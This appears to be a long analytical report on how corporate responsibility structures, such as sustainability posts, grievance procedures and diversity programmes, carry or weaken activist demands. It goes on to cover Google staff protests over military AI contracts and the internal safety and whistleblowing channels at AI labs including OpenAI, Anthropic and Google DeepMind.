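A responsibility structure can weaken a demand as well as carry it. Its staff may drop the parts they find awkward, outsiders may take its existence as proof that the company has acted when little has changed, or its rules may exclude the activists' cause. The company can also close the structure. Any of these can end in co-optation, but they have different causes, so activists need a different response to each.

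### Managers who drop part of the demand

American universities created recycling posts, and later sustainability posts, under pressure from students. In 2009 Northwestern University's new president received 1,500 postcards asking for a full-time sustainability position, and the university created one. The movement behind these requests wanted far more than greener buildings, and one of its organising guides covered a living wage, unionisation and Indigenous rights as well as recycling and global warming.

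Augustine (2021), in *We're Not Like Those Crazy Hippies*, examined what happened to this agenda once sustainability managers were in place. The study draws on 50 hours spent observing one manager, 29 interviews, and the drafts of STARS, a rating system that sustainability managers wrote together between 2006 and 2009 to define their work. The first draft closely matched the movement's aims. Hundreds of managers then commented anonymously on the drafts, and a committee revised them. The final version dropped 63% of the proposed indicators on social responsibility and community engagement, compared with 19% of those on campus operations.

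The cuts included equal pay for men and women, parental leave and benefits for same-sex partners. Some managers thought such items looked political, and one feared people would dismiss sustainability staff as "tree huggers". Others said social goals were too hard to measure, and one called diversity "a computational swamp". The managers dropped the same-sex partner benefits as too controversial, even though many large American companies already insured same-sex partners by then.

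Nobody seems to have forced the managers to ask for these cuts. Augustine found that they expected trustees and administrators to object, but found no record of clashes over these items and no sign that other departments wanted the work. The managers Augustine interviewed spoke of the movement with real commitment, although none had been deeply involved in it before taking the job. This suggests that people who care about a cause can still censor themselves to look neutral. However, the comments were anonymous and the interviews took place six or more years later, so the committed managers may not be the ones who asked for the cuts.

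The new posts may have weakened the outside pressure too. One manager thought the posts were "taking the teeth out of the activism" because students who might once have protested now worked in the sustainability office.

When a new student campaign then asked universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies, most sustainability managers kept out of it publicly. One said his boss had told him it was "not my sandbox". Some helped in secret, including one who closed his office door before explaining how he had shaped the debate. The manager Augustine was observing said he wouldn't take a stance, but over the next few months he arranged the funding and student support to bring the campaign's most prominent figure to his campus. At the event, he sat in the back row while students in "Divest" shirts introduced the speaker.

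So people in a post that has drifted from its original purpose can still be useful allies. But they took this risk for an issue that a movement was pressing at the time. They did not return, even in secret, to partner benefits or the cost of college, which no campaign had revived. Campaigners who disband after winning a post may therefore lose much of what they wanted from it. Finding such allies may be even harder in companies, because a sustainability manager would be encouraging colleagues who could lose their jobs, rather than students.

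### Success that shrinks the office

In large companies, responsibility managers can lose influence because their work succeeds. For *Reconsidering the 'Symmetry' Between Institutionalization and Professionalization*, Risi and Wickert (2017) conducted 85 interviews in Germany and Switzerland, 67 of them with managers responsible for social and environmental policy. Of the 85, 24 were follow-up interviews held about a year later to see what had changed.

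At first, responsibility managers were central because few others knew what the company needed to do. They taught the purchasing, personnel and accounting departments to do it themselves. As those departments learned, many of the managers lost staff, money and invitations to strategy meetings. At one utility company, the responsibility team shrank from nine people to six while the company's social and environmental practices became more established.

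Many of the responsibility managers had wanted to become unnecessary. "Our mission is fulfilled if we are no longer needed," one said. Risi and Wickert describe a compensation effect, in which other departments gain the influence that the responsibility managers lose. A purchasing manager who checks working conditions before signing any contract may well achieve more than a responsibility manager who has to ask someone else to check.

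There is reason to be cautious about this optimistic account, because people whose jobs are shrinking have a motive to describe that as success. Risi and Wickert also judged how established a company's practices were partly from reports and certificates, which don't necessarily show that conditions had improved. The other departments take over only the old demands. Purchasing may go on checking suppliers for child labour, while a campaigner with a new complaint, such as one about tax avoidance, finds nobody has the job of hearing it.

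A few managers kept their influence by taking on new issues. At one retailer, two members of the responsibility team moved to marketing, but the team's manager secured two new posts, one for hazardous chemicals in textiles and one for data privacy. Outside campaigns can help managers do this by raising issues that no other department yet understands. Responsibility managers therefore have both selfish and principled reasons to take a new campaign seriously.

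### Procedures that satisfy a court

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied structures that may never have worked. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in the United States but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* argues that they relied on "rational myths", stories about what a proper solution looks like, and modelled these on the public legal system. A grievance procedure, for example, somewhat resembles a court.

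*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reports that these structures showed good faith, but that companies often gave the new offices no real authority over the managers who hired, promoted and dismissed people. Outsiders can miss this weakness. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly took the mere presence of such structures as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to regulate end up shaping what it requires.

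In a 2000 case, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's procedure required her to complain first to that supervisor and didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged both flaws but still ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do." In a 1984 case, a personnel director had told an employee that it would be "useless" to use the grievance procedure, but an appeals court still faulted the employee for not using it.

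Krieger and colleagues used the same 1,024 opinions to find out who won. They counted a judge as having "deferred" to a structure if the judge treated it as evidence of fairness without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. For each structure a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower. With one such deferral, an employee's chance of winning would fall from 43%, the sample average, to about 20%. The odds were about 70% lower when judges examined a structure and found it adequate, so deference protected employers almost as much as a finding that the structure was adequate.

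A judge who had already decided for the employer might mention the procedure only to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues think this can't explain the whole pattern. The pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees. It also held in a type of ruling where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. These checks make the explanation less likely but don't rule it out. The data end in 1999 and can't show how many of the winning employers had discriminated.

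People other than judges may also make this mistake. Krieger and colleagues cite experiments by Kaiser and others (2013), in which white people and men read descriptions of invented organisations. If the description mentioned diversity structures, participants thought the organisation treated women and minorities fairly, even when other facts showed that it had put those groups at a disadvantage. Journalists and investors could easily react the same way. If they did, then in the simple model given earlier, a hollow structure would lower the chance that a campaign hurts the company, which would give the company less reason to concede.

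The main reply to Edelman is that activists can use hollow commitments against the company. *Repolitiser la diversité ?* (Buchter, 2019) studies French disability and LGBT activists whose employers had designed diversity programmes mainly to improve their own reputation. The activists used these programmes to make political demands again. *Companies Can Do Better than the Law* (Buchter, 2019) adds that insiders' campaigns for parental leave for same-sex couples and for a quota for disabled workers moved some French companies beyond symbolic compliance. Activists could use even a company's refusal as evidence that its promise was empty.

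Both accounts can be right because they involve different audiences. A busy judge may check only whether a procedure exists, while employees know how managers use it. A vague promise is therefore most useful to the company when nobody inside is willing or able to test it. The diversity committees and full-time staff that Kalev and colleagues studied did make a difference, however, so structures are not ineffective by default.

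### Causes that the rules leave out

Some activists have good tactics and still fail because the structure has no category for their cause. In *Why is it So Hard to Address Racism and Islamophobia in France?*, Buchter (2023) compared French activists who used similar tactics against different kinds of discrimination. Many used simulations to teach people about the effects of stigma. These worked well for disability, but one about discrimination against Muslim women who wear the hijab caused a political and media backlash. Internal networks helped LGBT employees challenge their companies. But when employees organised the same way against racism or Islamophobia, critics dismissed them as *communautariste* (roughly, putting their own group before the wider community), and the press treated their organising as a scandal.

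Buchter attributes this to France's colour-blind and secular approach, which discourages institutions from distinguishing people by race or religion. This makes discrimination hard to monitor and hard for activists to prove. LGBT groups could compare employers and publish the results, but a group that wanted to do the same for Black or Muslim employees would first have to identify employees by race or religion, which the rules discourage.

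A mentoring project for racial minorities and recruitment platforms for Muslim jobseekers failed, but organisations could succeed by offering the same services under a different description. *Addressing Racism and Islamophobia under the Rules of Colorblindness* (Buchter, 2023) follows one non-profit, Rainbow, that publicly worked on "diversity" and "underprivileged neighborhoods", categories the French state accepts. Rainbow quietly used these categories to address racism and Islamophobia in its training and recruitment services. Colour-blind recruitment favours anonymous CVs, which hide who the applicant is, but Rainbow offered employers video CVs and presented the applicants' differences as an advantage.

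This got Rainbow into companies that would probably have refused an openly anti-racist group, but the new name has drawbacks. A programme for poor neighbourhoods doesn't help a Muslim accountant who grew up in a rich one. The company also makes no public promise about racism that activists could later hold it to, so the tactic that worked against hollow diversity policies is harder to use.

It is hard to say how much of the problem comes from the colour-blind rules. Hostility towards Muslims could produce the same backlash in a country that counted people by religion, and a comparison within France can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of hostility. If hostility matters more, changing the rules would help less than Buchter's account suggests.

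### When the company withdraws the structure

American employers could name the groups their diversity programmes were for, and for decades the federal government pushed its contractors to do so. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order revoking the 1965 executive order behind contractors' affirmative action plans. His order also required contractors to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. The federal government had done more than any other outsider to make companies put someone in charge of diversity, and it was now giving them a reason to remove that person.

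Meta disbanded its diversity team that month, shortly before the order. The same month, Target ended its diversity goals and stopped taking part in HRC's Corporate Equality Index. Leaving the index also weakened outside campaigners, because it is harder to embarrass a company with a ranking it no longer supplies with information.

Employee networks were easier to keep because volunteers cost little, but some companies narrowed what they could do. In July 2024 the tractor maker John Deere had already limited its employee groups to professional networking, mentoring and recruitment. In March 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, warned that companies could break the law by restricting such groups to people of a particular race or sex. A network can still press for better policies after opening its membership to everyone,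 but not if the company only lets it offer mentoring, even though it keeps its name, members and page on the company website.

A structure can also survive under a new name. Some companies only renamed their diversity programmes, so company announcements are a poor guide to how much insiders lost.

Withdrawing a structure can hurt a company's sales. In May 2025 Target reported lower sales and listed the reaction to its January changes among the causes, along with weak consumer confidence and uncertainty over tariffs. Not every company gave way. Costco's board defended its diversity programme in January 2025, and shareholders cast more than 98% of their votes against a proposal that questioned it.

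The cuts give insider activists a reason to move a demand out of the office that first took it up. A company can end a diversity team with one memo, but it would find it harder to undo a benefit that thousands of employees already use or a clause in its supplier contracts. The responsibility managers who gave their work to other departments may therefore have protected it, even as they lost influence.

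### How to tell a working structure from a hollow one

The size and budget of a responsibility department are unreliable signs of whether it carries a demand or blunts it. Risi and Wickert suggest that a large department may mean that the rest of the company has done little, or that the company is managing its image to avoid more expensive demands. A department may shrink because it has finished its work or because it has lost an internal conflict.

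Looking at how the company uses the structure is more informative, and judges sometimes do this. In a 1986 case that Krieger and colleagues describe, a power company refused to promote a woman because its policy restricted the employment of relatives and her husband also worked there. She won after the court found that the company had often ignored the policy for men whose wives worked there, that nobody had mentioned it to her until she complained, and that her promotion would not have broken it anyway. The table applies the same approach to other structures, using the failures described above.

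| What to check | Sign of a working structure | Sign of a hollow one |
|---|---|---|
| The original demand | It is still in the mandate, or there is a recorded reason for dropping it | The awkward parts disappeared without a decision |
| Complaints | Staff can bypass the person they accuse and have protection from retaliation | The complaint goes first to the accused, or staff say that complaining is useless |
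| Rules | They bind senior people too | Managers bring them up only after someone complains |
| Results | A named person answers for progress towards a goal | The company reports only events and training sessions |
| Work passed to other departments | Each task has a budget and someone responsible | Nobody can say who does it now |
| Changes to the mandate | They need a board decision or consultation with staff | One executive can make them quietly |

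No study has tested these signs together, and some matter more than others. The evidence is strongest for making someone accountable for a goal, because Kalev and colleagues measured its effects across hundreds of workplaces. The last row is mostly an inference from the recent cuts.

Published reports show few of these things, so outsiders usually need an insider to tell them. Outsiders can also misjudge an office that looks hollow. The sustainability manager who sat in the back row had no mandate to work on fossil fuel investments and had refused to take a position on them, but he arranged the funding for the campaign's biggest speaker. A campaigner who publicly attacked his office as a sham would have been attacking someone who had helped the campaign, so a private conversation is worth having first.

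## What have ethics teams and protesting staff achieved at technology companies?

Some employees at technology companies press their employer through mass protest, while others work on ethics as their job. Google is the most useful example because its staff have twice made much the same demand, that the company stay out of military AI. They won in 2018 but lost in 2026. Earlier in 2026, an internal ethics review had led Google to drop out of a contest to build software for military drones, without any public protest.

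### How staff ended a military contract in 2018

Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When employees found out, they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 signed, and several resigned. Google had no rule about military work, so the employees appealed to its old motto, "Don't be evil". Hundreds of academics supported them in an open letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons.

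Google let the contract expire. In June 2018 it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, such as weapons mainly designed to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. It also set up a formal process for reviewing projects against the principles. Later that year it dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing the principles, though it also said it lacked some of the required security certifications.

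The employees therefore had no responsibility structure to work through when they won the policy, and the company created one afterwards. This fits McDonnell and colleagues' finding that companies often adopt such structures under pressure.

The protest changed Google more than it changed the Pentagon. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, Google's Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work. But in March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven.

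### The ethics council and the ethical AI team

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on applying its AI principles. Employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition arguing that these views contradicted Google's stated values, and academics and campaigners outside the company added their names. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

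That decision lasted, but all it did was remove the council. The council could only give advice and was due to meet just four times that year, so it would not have been a powerful ally for staff, though it would have given a few outsiders a formal way to question Google's AI work.

The next dispute at Google involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team. She had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models. Managers said it did not meet Google's standards for publication and asked her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had objected. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

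Well over a thousand Google employees and many outside academics signed a letter of protest, and members of Congress wrote to Pichai. He apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff, and Google changed how it handled senior employees' departures. But Gebru did not return, and in February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct.

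In this case it was managers who invoked a procedure, the internal review of research papers. Gebru had a senior ethics post and a lot of support inside and outside the company, but no authority over whether Google let her publish.

### How Google removed the weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue, citing global competition for leadership in AI. By then, most of the outside pressure came from rivals and from governments that wanted the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023, criticised the change. Executives had written the pledge and could remove it, and staff had no formal way to stop them.

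Google had started returning to military work well before then. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. The pledge lasted nearly seven years and may have kept Google out of some weapons projects, but it did not stop the company from becoming a large military supplier.

The test in the revised principles is whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, told staff that the principles had not changed. Turner (2026) disagrees in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, arguing that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. This argument seems right about the pledge's value to insiders. An employee could once point to a sentence that ruled out a weapon, but under the new wording would have to win an argument about harms and benefits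 with the executives who wanted the contract.

### The attempt to stop the 2026 deal

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court.

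Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to keep Google from accepting the terms that Anthropic had refused. Turner thought the company had learned to ignore petitions but might listen to someone it could not replace, and decided to appeal to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Within a day or two, about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act.

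Dean and other Google employees then signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic that Protect Democracy, an outside nonprofit, was preparing. According to the New York Times report, which Turner quotes, the brief added to officials' worries that Google might sign a deal and later back out. So the employees probably made Google a less attractive supplier for a while, although their own management had not conceded anything.

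Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and a plan for a review body. The cloud division would hold two of the body's seven seats, and the body could delay a contract by at most ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would show that they had. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Turner never received an assessment.

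Turner followed the usual advice on issue selling but, unlike the French LGBT activists with their free programmes, had no way to embarrass an employer that refused. The proposal was private, and Google had already withdrawn its public promise. (Turner's is the only detailed account of these events, and the policy staff may have had reasons for not replying.)

On 27 April, news organisations reported that more than 580 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse all classified work. The signatories argued that Google would be unable to see what the military did with its models on networks cut off from the internet. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The two sides must have nearly finished negotiating by then, so the letter probably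 came too late to affect the terms.

The contract permits "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts say this wording does not bind the Pentagon. The government can also ask Google to adjust its safety settings. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, thinks the contract requires Google to remove safeguards that interfere with lawful uses.

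### Why the same demand failed the second time

The model given earlier suggests two reasons. One is that refusing had become more expensive. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract, but in 2026 it had just seen the Pentagon try to cut a competitor off from every defence contractor.

Staff could probably also threaten Google with less harm than before. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports an interview with a former employee who had resigned over Maven. She said that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that after Maven Google had made it harder to organise by closing its internal social network and many internal mailing lists. Some employees did not know about the letter. Other AI companies had accepted similar terms, so Google could expect to share any public criticism with them.

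The number of signatures supports the same conclusion, though the comparison is a little unfair because organisers of the 2026 letter had less time before Google signed. The Maven letter collected about 4,000 signatures over several weeks. The 2026 letter had about 1,000 by early May, when the company was roughly twice the size it had been in 2018.

The reaction to OpenAI's Pentagon deal suggests that outside pressure also mattered. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised and said the company would renegotiate parts of the deal. Google's contract appears more permissive but attracted less attention. Google had not announced it to staff, and by then the public may have been tired of the subject.

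### What happened after the letter

The deal was still in place in October, when Google defended its military work by saying that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles and gives staff safe channels for raising concerns. Several people had resigned by then. A director left in June and accused management of having lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Turner left too. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who left that month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI, according to a Chinese summary (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

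In August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Dean left the company. Even Turner says that no public information links Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal, so there is little basis for counting it as a result of the campaign. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes other serious problems at the lab.

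The most sustained response came from staff in London who wanted a union. In May two unions asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 DeepMind employees. After months of meetings, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing a WIRED story, reports that a union official said management had treated the request as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff on both sides.

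The organisers want employees to be able to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on technology that automates killing. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the company's lawyers say a union could negotiate only over matters such as pay, holidays and hours. This argument has some force, because British law covers those subjects by default when a union wins recognition through the committee. The employees could therefore win the ballot and still need the company's agreement to negotiate over military contracts.

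They may already have won a smaller concession. Liguori published a clause in her contract that banned her from criticising DeepMind for the rest of her life, and the company is now looking to change such clauses for existing staff. Steinhorn, who spoke mainly to union supporters, credits Liguori's campaign, which is plausible given the timing. Google would give up little by making the change, but staff who later leave could more safely tell outsiders what they know.

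### What ethics staff told researchers

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at large technology companies, most of them "ethics owners", who are responsible for getting the rest of the company to deal with ethical questions. Nearly all said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. One had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out business customers. This made her a gatekeeper in Gould and Fernandez's sense, because she brought an outside standard into the company in a form her colleagues could use.

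Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners worked within three beliefs common in the industry: that its talented people are the best judges of ethical problems, that those problems have technical solutions, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. They worry that a complaint about a product's effect on society can easily become a checklist or a piece of software for measuring bias. These tools can help, but they give engineers the impression that they have dealt with ethics, and they don't allow for the conclusion that the company should not build the product.

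*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes the daily work of ethics staff, based on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff, and about 40 hours spent at industry events in 2022. Product teams were generally friendly, but ethics staff usually had no authority to require a change or delay a launch, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". Others first tried to win over the most influential person on a team.

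This worked with some teams but failed with others, where there were three main obstacles. First, managers cared most about launching products on time, and they often consulted ethics staff only when a product was nearly ready. Second, companies rewarded measurable results such as revenue and user numbers. A former intern said his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its product down, and he never saw evidence that strong. This is the comparison in the simple model, except that the company could measure the cost of acting much more easily than the harm. Third, frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on, and the intern had three bosses in three months.

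People who raised problems also took personal risks. One man left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to have to become a whistleblower and had no protection. Many interviewees mentioned Gebru's departure from Google as a warning, especially for people from marginalised groups. Google's treatment of her may therefore have made ethics staff at other companies more cautious.

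A few worked at companies with stronger rules, which required an assessment early in a product's development and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. They mostly liked this arrangement, and it fits the evidence from Kalev and colleagues that making someone responsible gets better results than relying on goodwill.

Both studies predate the military contracts of 2026. They describe a period when much of the work concerned whether software treated different groups fairly. Their samples may also miss the most restrictive employers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements. One of the four researchers worked at Google, which may have helped with access but made some people less frank.

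### Mass protest and the ethics office compared

Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon drone contest shows that an ethics review can sometimes do more than persuade. The contest offered $100 million in prizes for software that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google withdrew on 11 February 2026, even though its proposal had been among the successful ones. Records reviewed for Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) indicate that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, and both reasons may have played a part.

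Google could leave the contest quietly, without admitting that critics were right or publicly refusing a Pentagon request. A public refusal would have been risky while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. Mass protest makes withdrawing harder, because a company that gives way in public encourages further demands and may anger a powerful customer.

But a decision that a company doesn't publicize does little for anyone outside it. Metcalf and colleagues found that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so others cannot learn from those choices. Campaigners heard about the drone decision more than two months later, and only because of a leak. They could not hold Google to it as a precedent, whereas they could hold Google to the principles it published in 2018.

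Protesters can also raise questions that an ethics office has no power to settle. In the Maven letter, staff asked for a company-wide rule, and for several years they had one. The review process began as a way to apply that rule, so the 2018 protesters may deserve some credit for the drone decision, even though Google had deleted the rule a year before that decision.

The classified deal avoided the kind of scrutiny that stopped the drone project. Reviewers could see what the drone software was for and object to it, but under the April contract Google supplies a general-purpose model and does not learn how the military uses it, so an ethics review has no specific use to assess. The employees' letter asked Google to refuse all classified work for much the same reason.

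## Which channels inside AI labs could carry an outside safety demand?

Unlike Google's ethics reviewers, the safety bodies at AI labs assess the models themselves, so they can discuss whether a model is dangerous without knowing who will use it. Outside campaigners have no seat on these bodies. An employee can sometimes bring them a campaigner's demand, but the labs restrict what the employee may then tell the campaigner.

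### OpenAI's safety bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. The group works under the *Preparedness Framework*, the policy on severe risks that OpenAI revised in April 2025. Executives can approve or reject its recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2024 OpenAI gave the committee, along with the full board, the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. At least one member shares many outsiders' worries. Shortly before joining the committee, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2026) warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce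 the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

An outside demand for a new rule would have to start lower down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, lists who may propose changes to it: the advisory group, executives, and the heads of safety, preparedness, security, compliance and legal affairs. An ordinary researcher would have to persuade one of them. Material changes then go to the committee, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. This gives campaigners a dated record of each change to compare with what the company later does.

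OpenAI also has a Mission Advisory Council, whose role is much less clear. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were dismissed for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to the council, the committee and the advisory group as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. But neither the governance framework nor OpenAI's policy on raising concerns gives the council a role, so employees have no documented way to bring it a demand.

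### What happens to a concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy lets anyone who works for the company, including contractors and interns, escalate a safety concern (OpenAI, 2026). They can use the anonymous Integrity Line, which the company's Compliance team manages. The team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then conclude that the right people are already handling the matter as a business or policy decision, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI stresses that this process is not a formal investigation.

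This strongly affects which demands can get through. Suppose campaigners want OpenAI to train its next model more slowly. An employee who reports this as a concern will probably learn that executives considered the question and decided against it. But if the employee can show that a team skipped a test required by the Preparedness Framework, Compliance can investigate a specific breach. An intentional breach also counts as misconduct, which has a stricter procedure. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assign it to an investigator and give an update within 30 days.

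The procedure is therefore more useful to campaigners who want OpenAI to follow its existing rules than to those who want new ones. Gildan's critics had the same advantage when they asked the company to follow its own code of conduct.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic ties its safeguards to how capable its models are. Since the October 2024 version, staff have been able to report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. That version also promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. In it, Anthropic committed not to use clauses that forbid criticism of a company, known as non-disparagement clauses, to stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. This commitment doesn't allow staff to hand over confidential documents.

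Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Under the 2024 policy, the board had to consult the trust before changing the policy. These powers are substantial but poorly suited to a single complaint, because choosing directors can change who runs the company over several years, whereas a campaigner may want a decision about one model next month.

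Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review the plan for a model that may be reaching a dangerous level of capability. Google has disclosed much less than OpenAI about what happens when staff report a concern.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it can decide | May staff discuss the matter with outsiders? |
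|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Executives brief it; Compliance can refer staff concerns | It can delay a release | With authorities, yes; with others, only what is not confidential |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Its members; Compliance can refer staff concerns | It recommends safeguards, which executives can reject | The same |
| OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council | No documented procedure for staff | No documented powers over safety decisions | The same |
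| OpenAI's Compliance team and Integrity Line | Everyone who works for OpenAI | It can refer a safety concern upwards or close it | The same |
| Anthropic's procedure for policy breaches | Staff, anonymously if they wish | The officer can investigate and correct a breach | With authorities, yes; with others, they may criticise but not reveal confidential information |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board consults it; no documented procedure for staff | It chooses a majority of directors | The same as for other Anthropic staff |
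| Google DeepMind's councils | Mainly teams whose models need a review | They review plans for dangerous capabilities | With authorities, yes; with others, only what is not confidential |

The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are based on policies from 2024 and 2025, and both companies revise them often. A researcher can also talk informally to a member of any of these bodies. In a lab where people know each other well, that may work better than a formal report.

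### The Right to Warn letter

Many of the protections that lab employees now have followed a dispute over what people could say after leaving OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there on governance and safety, resigned in spring 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He risked losing shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI. In May the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign these agreements, which also banned them from mentioning that the agreements existed.

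OpenAI quickly promised not to cancel anyone's shares. It also said it would drop the clauses against criticising the company from its standard exit agreements, and release former employees from theirs unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

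- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of them over risks.
- They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- They should support a culture of open criticism.
- They should not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

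Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. He still works there and leads a research team, so signing evidently didn't end his career, but one case is weak evidence about the risk to others.

Labs have gone furthest on the first principle. Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in June 2024 and said it would not enforce existing ones. But OpenAI made its main concession in May, before the letter came out, so Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage probably deserve more of the credit.

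The labs have only partly met the second principle. OpenAI (2026) dates its Integrity Line to April 2024, so the letter did not cause that either. But the company has since broadened what staff can report. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covered AI safety only where someone had broken a law, regulation or company policy. The January 2026 version covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm. Reports still go to the company's own Compliance team rather than to an independent organisation.

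Outsiders have also pressed labs to publish their reporting policies. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, Anthropic said it had a policy but had not made it public. AIWI, which campaigns for publication, found in January 2026 that OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full policy, although Anthropic had promised to do the same. AIWI argues that these policies contain no trade secrets. That seems right, and it would make publication one of the easiest demands for a lab to grant, so the slow progress is not encouraging.

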